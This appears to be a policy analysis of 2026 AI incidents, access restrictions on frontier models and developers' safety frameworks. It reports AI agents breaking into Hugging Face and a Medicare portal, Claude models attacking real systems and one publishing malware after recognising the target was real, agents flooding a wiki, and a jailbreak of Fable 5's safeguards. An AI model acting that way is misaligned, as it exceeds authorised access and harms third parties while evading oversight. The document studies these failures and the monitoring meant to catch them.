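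By this count, OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to connect the attack with its own agents. By then, 55 days had passed since its staff first saw an agent online without permission, and the alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

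For much of this period, someone had already seen the signs, and OpenAI's difficulty was deciding what to do about them. A rule requiring staff to stop any test whose agents act outside their own machines would have ended the June run without anyone having to judge how serious it was. The rule might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have fixed the visible flaws and started again, as it did in July. It would also have stopped some harmless tests.

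If OpenAI had responded earlier, it might have changed the model as well as the test. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI talk at a security conference to date the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June. The new model had access to the shared service and to the messages earlier agents had left there. According to OpenAI's report, the model mainly responsible for the attack trained while the message board existed. If this was the model in Willison's timeline, OpenAI had 16 days after 26 May to close the board before training began. Deleting the messages later would not have removed what the model had learned from them.

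OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If the people called in for a serious alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

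Even a prompt decision takes time to carry out. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack. The company then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after learning of its agents' part in the attack.

### Older incidents that nobody had noticed

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its records for other misconduct, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It found that on 18 June an agent researching medical spending had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents released to the Australian parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent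 evaluation and training runs". The company therefore learned of the access up to eight weeks after it happened.

OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email. Australia's own systems had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why.

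The harm was slight, since the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the portal's owners did not learn of the flaw for about twelve weeks, and could not repair it until then. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying he had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

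OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July also led Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

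The model was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration involving an outside testing partner had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The models at first treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models' dispositions. In September it wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

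Anthropic found the six runs involved, out of 141,006, within two days of starting to look, but the evidence had been in its records for up to about three months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic thinks that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

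| Case | When it happened in 2026 | When the developer learned of it | Detection lag | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the first break-in | An alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days | A search of old records after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's earliest test incident | April | 23–24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |

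### Cases that the companies chose to report

The companies decided which incidents to publish and supplied most of the dates, so nobody can calculate a typical detection lag from these cases. Companies may catch many problems within minutes and see no reason to announce them, which would make the usual lag shorter than the table suggests. They may also never discover some problems, which therefore can't appear in the table.

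Outside researchers have found at least one incident that OpenAI did not publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report, led by the Nightingale Collective, on roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and the researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

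The independent review of the Hugging Face attack had a narrow scope too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings of May and June and the decision to let the test continue. Government testers can fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that AISI reported an incident from its own tests in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

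### A late sign leaves less of the window

Each day of detection lag leaves one day less to decide on a limit and put it in place. Suppose again that the window is 40 days, that managers need five days to agree on a limit, and that engineers have already built the controls. If the company notices the problem after nine days, as in the Hugging Face case, the limit is in force on day 14, with 26 days to spare. If it notices after 55 days, the limit comes 20 days too late, and if it notices after 12 weeks, 49 days too late.

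If a problem with Mythos Preview had begun on the first day of internal use and stayed hidden for 55 days, Anthropic would have discovered it 13 days after announcing that outside partners would have access to the model.

A long delay in noticing a fault also lets it affect newer models. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, and the company learned about all of them in the same two days. If it had noticed the earliest incident at once, it could probably have closed the internet connection before the later tests began.

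A company need not wait for a sign if it has a limit in force from the start, but it has to know that the limit works. Anthropic had intended those test environments to have no internet access, a sensible limit to set in advance, and it told the models in their instructions that they had none. For about three months, the limit was not actually in place. Anthropic believes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the mistake sooner.

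## Limits on release: who was given access, and how fast that was decided

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff six weeks before announcing who else could use it, which gave the company time to choose its partners. In June 2026 the US government reportedly gave Anthropic ninety minutes to cut foreign users off from a related model, Claude Fable 5, and the company could comply in that time only by cutting off everyone. Both restrictions were meant to keep hacking tools from attackers.

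OpenAI had moved more slowly with GPT-2, which it released in stages over most of 2019. It also shared the model with selected partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to become good enough for propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI was therefore being careful partly because of models it had not yet built. It later reported that about six months passed between training GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023. By 2026, developers were restricting models because of abilities that tests had already shown, and their rivals were sometimes only weeks behind.

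### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's evidence came from its own tests. In one, it gave its models flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and asked them to write working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but he believes the warning because maintainers of widely used software were already reporting a surge of real flaws found with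 AI.

Anthropic set a condition for lifting the limit but no date. It said it wanted to offer models of this kind to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would try those safeguards first on a less risky model. On 2 June it widened access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. By then Anthropic was no longer deciding alone. Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, an August essay on AI policy, that Anthropic had wanted to expand Glasswing and "was stopped". A developer may be unable to loosen a limit it chose freely once officials rely on it.

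On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, limiting what people could do with the model instead of who could use it. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for selected users with some safeguards lifted. If a Fable user asked about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic also switched users to Opus 4.8 if it suspected them of copying Fable by training another model on its answers, but at first it did not tell them. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

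### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, Amazon told senior White House officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those it employed. The company had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

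The directive did not describe the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. According to the Los Angeles Times, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that he saw no risk that other public models, some of them Chinese, did not already pose.

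An anonymous senior White House official said the government had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But the government never publicly described a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew something its critics did not. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, so the agreement of so many independent experts is better evidence that the order was a mistake, although most of them had no access to the government's reasons either.

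On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations in the United States. In exchange for the restored access, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers had no guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

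### What an agreed procedure might have saved

The most visible harm was that Americans lost access too, although the order only required excluding foreign nationals. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises developers to consider whether they need one. Because of the order, people who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost access to it for two weeks.

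The government already had early access to Fable, and that did not prevent this. Officials had helped to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours on the work in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find narrower ones. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how bad a jailbreak had to be before the model came off the market. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak is enough, no leading developer could release anything.

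Foreign governments and companies also learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. RUSI expects this to encourage some countries to build their own systems and others to adopt open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. An order meant to protect American security could then leave more of the world using models that the US government cannot restrict.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. Before an emergency suspension, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

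The 30-day expiry would not have shortened the Fable suspension, which lasted only 19 days. A published severity threshold and a quick appeal might have shortened it. The requirement of ongoing harm is harder to defend for a model with a new ability. If a jailbreak let anyone attack a power grid, officials could not suspend the model until the attacks began. Requiring officials to find that serious harm was likely and imminent would still make them explain their decision, but would let them act before the attacks.

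### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone outside the company had it. OpenAI had shown the government the model's capabilities and its launch plans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to the commerce secretary two days earlier. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released the model only to about 20 approved customers, although by its own assessment the model did not cross its risk threshold. TechCentral reported that Altman said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

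Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at its launch on 30 September. Under a programme called Fairwind, it vetted organisations, admitted only approved teams within them and forbade them to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google gave no date for a wider release at launch, but on 13 October Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers. Consumers needed a paid subscription, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

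| Model | Limit in 2026 | Who decided | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from 7 April | Anthropic | 56 days, then about 200 organisations |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn from all users on 12 June | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted organisations from 30 September | Google | 13 days |

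The Fable suspension lasted only six days longer than the restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon, but it did more damage because customers lost a product they were already using. Nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 Sol or Argon, so most customers only had to wait. The difference is a practical reason to settle release limits before launch, even for people who doubt that the limits need to last long.

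Thirteen days is enough for outside testers to look for jailbreaks, but it gives software makers very little time for repairs, so repairs can't have been the main purpose of the restriction. Glasswing, which had lasted eight weeks before Anthropic widened it, was much better suited to repairs.

### The 30-day review

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer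 can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They then choose together which "trusted partners" get access next.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early version would also have made the process mandatory. Under the signed order, nothing in the section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence.

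The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe the review as coming before public release. The public also has to wait for the partner stage, and the order doesn't limit how long that lasts. OpenAI's partner stage for GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days. If a developer used the full 30 days and then held a partner stage of the same length, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did.

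Anthropic could have fitted a full 30-day review of Mythos Preview into the time it took anyway. To finish by 7 April, the review would have had to start on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. But a developer with a close rival might lose its lead during a review. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview by 16 days, so if Anthropic alone had waited another 30 days, OpenAI would have released first. A month's review would also use up a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models.

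How much the review holds up a developer also depends on whether it can do other work in the meantime. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government then tests the model customers will get, but the developer can't complete the review while it is still training the model. It can still use the month to run its own tests and prepare its partners.

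Axios also reports that the framework would limit employees' access to the model during the review and require secure storage and detailed logs of who used it. It isn't clear from this account whether these employees work for the developer or the government. If they work for the developer, the review would limit internal use in the weeks when a new model is least understood. It would also reduce the kind of everyday use that exposed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

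Leicht expects the 30 days to stretch. He argues that once officials can see a model before its release, they can delay the release by finishing their tests a little late, without having to forbid it. The order doesn't say what happens if the tests run late. Joining the process also doesn't protect a developer from a sudden government restriction, because the government can use its separate export-control powers, as it did against Fable.

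### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. They finished by the deadline at the start of August, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments.

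People who had heard the framework described said it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Its review does not cover open-weight models, whose release cannot be reversed.

An agreed procedure saves time only for developers who know it. The companies that saw the framework can plan a launch around it, while smaller ones have to guess. Critics told Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Commentators with very different politics have concluded that the process is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary pre-approval in June, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view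 in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, after the framework was finished.

The government's main testing centre, CAISI, has meanwhile become weaker. By November it had a new name, no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the Associated Press that it had also stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). On 3 December the administration met companies that had signed a separate accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines cover how companies supervise their models and do not limit how long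 the government may take to decide on a release.

### Who gets left out

The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, objects that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Whoever controls access decides which businesses get the best tools and can use that power to punish opponents. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, so the Fable order three months later looked to some people like part of the same quarrel. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a similar worry about officials helping to choose trusted partners.

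The Stimson Center also thinks restriction distracts from a better remedy, much like Toner's, which is to repair software faster and build systems that can withstand an attack. Yet the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but it objects to making such restrictions routine.

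In May, Leicht's *Cut Off* described how routine staged access might work. Security agencies would get each new model first, then large American companies, then customers who had passed strict checks. Start-ups and most foreign users would come last, often with a weaker version, and by then the next model would already be going through the same process. He noted that security firms in allied countries had already searched the list of Glasswing partners and found only American corporations. RUSI described Anthropic's expansion in June as partly an attempt to make amends to European organisations. However, the terms of the Fable settlement then kept Mythos 5 inside the United States.

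Leicht gives reasons besides security for this queue. Running the best models takes a lot of scarce computing power, so developers would have to ration them even if nobody feared misuse. He also suspects that the NSA would like to know which flaws a new model can find before software makers fix them, since it may be using some of those flaws itself. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to hesitate before letting the NSA decide which models the government sees first.

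By August, Leicht had come to think that some government control was inevitable and partly justified, and he wanted to divide it among civilian agencies, Congress and independent testers. The European Union's rules are more open. Its AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under a published law, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. But RUSI notes that the European rules still do not define how much access testers should get.

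### How much software defenders repaired

People who support restricted access reply that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners find 3,000 serious flaws and software makers can fix 20 a day. If the restriction lasts 100 days, 1,000 flaws will remain when it ends. At 40 a day, the software makers would finish in 75 days. Extending the restriction by 50 days would also give them enough time, but only if no rival released a similar model before then.

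There is good evidence that individual flaws were fixed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison traced the fix to 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic announced the model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said Linux's maintainers had also fixed several flaws that let an ordinary user take control of a machine.

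The overall effect is much less certain. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, but someone has to check each report, write a fix and get it to users, and many of the people who do this were already overworked. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, said before the launch that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports. Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners free use of its models and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the model to find flaws and write fixes, but they still need people to review the results.

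A published fix can help attackers until users install it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Anyone counting completed repairs would therefore also have to record how long each one took to reach users.

The June order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute repairs. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the clearinghouse published how many flaws its members had fixed and how quickly, developers would have a better basis for deciding how long a restricted release should last.

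## Limits written down in advance, and whether they held

Anthropic already had a published policy on dangerous models when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it wrote in the model's system card that the policy did not require this. The policy had thresholds for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, for sabotage and for automating research, but none for hacking. OpenAI had a hacking threshold with two levels, and four months later it announced that a model called Astra might have crossed the higher one.

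Both companies had made if-then commitments so that they could settle hard decisions before a product was at stake. In 2026 these commitments helped most where the company had already worked out what it would do once the condition was met.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Several groups of people have to make judgments before an if-then commitment has any effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps. OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track, looking for abilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. In April 2025 OpenAI had three such categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

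OpenAI then describes two thresholds for each category. A model is at the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It is at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous biological agent.

Before release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model and compare the scores with thresholds they set in advance. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later learn to get more out of it. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies by outside groups.

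A panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel considers the scores but is not bound by them. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways the harm could occur and pick a safeguard for each. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and what result counts as a pass. The panel can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's executives make the final decision and may reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

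A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A test also has to give enough warning. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should raise the alarm while the model would still need six times as much computing power to reach the threshold. If the company tests again each time computing power has grown fourfold, a model that only just passes one test cannot reach the threshold before the next. In notes on the history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

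### Anthropic's early promises

Anthropic's first policy paired each level of capability with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its record and reported some small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work.

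It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running on their own, so that reaching it required more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had adopted the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the danger, and had since decided that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. Sceptics of early rules would expect revisions like this. The first rule was a placeholder, and it apparently did no harm before Anthropic replaced it about a year later.

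The October 2024 version also required Anthropic to make the case that a model was well short of a threshold, instead of waiting for a test to show that the model had crossed it. This change affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

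Anthropic could do this because it had been building the safeguards since at least the previous October, when it published a plan for them. The plan included filters that check requests and answers as the model writes, and a rule that nobody could access the model's weights without a colleague's approval. Of all the commitments in the two companies' policies, this one came closest to working as intended.

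On 14 May, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of ASL-3. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording also excluded other sophisticated insiders, and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been correcting a promise no company could keep, or lowering the standard to match the security it had ready. Theft by insiders is one of the main dangers of keeping a powerful model in-house, so the exclusion matters more for internal use than "minor" suggests.

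### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

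Anthropic also argues that it knows too little to write detailed rules. It could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, and it had come to see fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid". Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

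A company that cannot foresee the right safeguards has reason to replace a list of them with a general standard, but it can still promise to stop if it fails to meet that standard. Only the argument about rivals supports dropping that promise.

Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its working definition of "highly capable" is able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

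The condition about a lead is hard to apply. Anthropic expected the lead with Mythos Preview to last at least six months, but by one measure it lasted 16 days, so a pause that depended on it would have been very short. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can pause whenever it sees fit. It could already do so, and the sentence does not commit it to pausing.

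Many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else would make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Mowshowitz thought a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments left out a lot but was not wrong.

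In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy. It announced the change openly, with its board's approval, and before any public sign that a model had forced it to choose. But the company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge without this condition. The theory of time inconsistency would predict that it would drop the pledge as competition intensified. Its decision also shows other developers' staff, and regulators, that a company may withdraw a promise to stop before the promise has been tested.

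The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself, though it describes these goals as less binding than hard commitments. Anthropic kept revising the policy about once every five weeks. The version history in its July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates between 2 April and 8 July. Some tightened the policy, such as the 29 April update, which let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that the board consults on changes to the policy, ask for outside review of a Risk Report.

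### The model that missed the risk report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect and its staff began using Mythos Preview. The report did not cover that model, and after Anthropic revealed in April when staff had begun using it, people publicly asked why the report had left it out.

Under the policy, a Risk Report has to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has to publish a discussion of the model within 30 days of that determination. The system card of 7 April met this deadline if Anthropic made the determination on 8 March or later. If it made the determination on 24 February, the discussion was due by 26 March and the card was 12 days late.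 Anthropic could show whether it met the deadline by publishing the date of the determination.

The omission may have been innocent, since Anthropic probably wrote the report before its 24-hour review was over and before the worst behaviour appeared. But the company had already seen the jump in ability that prompted the review. The policy lets the company decide when the 30 days begin, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline. Counting from the first day of internal use would remove that judgment.

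The old policy might not have delayed internal use either. If a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, the policy required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic would have had to judge whether Mythos Preview had reached that point, and it had just called that kind of judgment too subjective.

### What OpenAI had left blank

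OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second version in April 2025. Under the second version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

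For the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it would need strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use. It gave no such list for the Critical level, but wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

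When this version came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, judged it clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". The article argued that the document was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI could reasonably leave the Critical safeguards undefined in 2025, because it could not yet know what such a model would be able to do. Halting development is also a strict default, since the company would lose a week of development for every week it lacked a standard. That gives OpenAI a reason to write the standard early, but only if it expects to obey the requirement to halt.

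Before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had warned in the framework that models able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. But it tied the safeguards for this risk to large-scale internal deployment, and the agents in the attack were running in a test.

### Astra, from first doubt to release

The table counts from the day OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra.

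| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level and pauses some work on it |
| 11 | 18 August | It announces that it had paused some training for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 21 | 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 25 | 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
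| 27 | 3 September | It begins releasing Astra to selected customers |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a quick first decision. After a few days of test results, the company concluded one night that it could not rule out the Critical level and told the public the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

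Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework required a halt for a Critical model, and some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical on 7 August. For a model that is only forecast to reach that level, the framework requires additional safeguards during development and does not explicitly mention a halt. OpenAI could also say that waiting until 1 September to confirm the level gave it time to specify the safeguards first. On this reading, OpenAI followed the framework's wording, but it also had considerable control over when the strictest rule began to apply, much as Anthropic had over its 30-day deadline.

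OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other jobs waited for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, and later wrote that the two weeks had followed the attack. The attack alone might have led to much of this work, so nobody outside the company can say how much the framework lengthened the pause.

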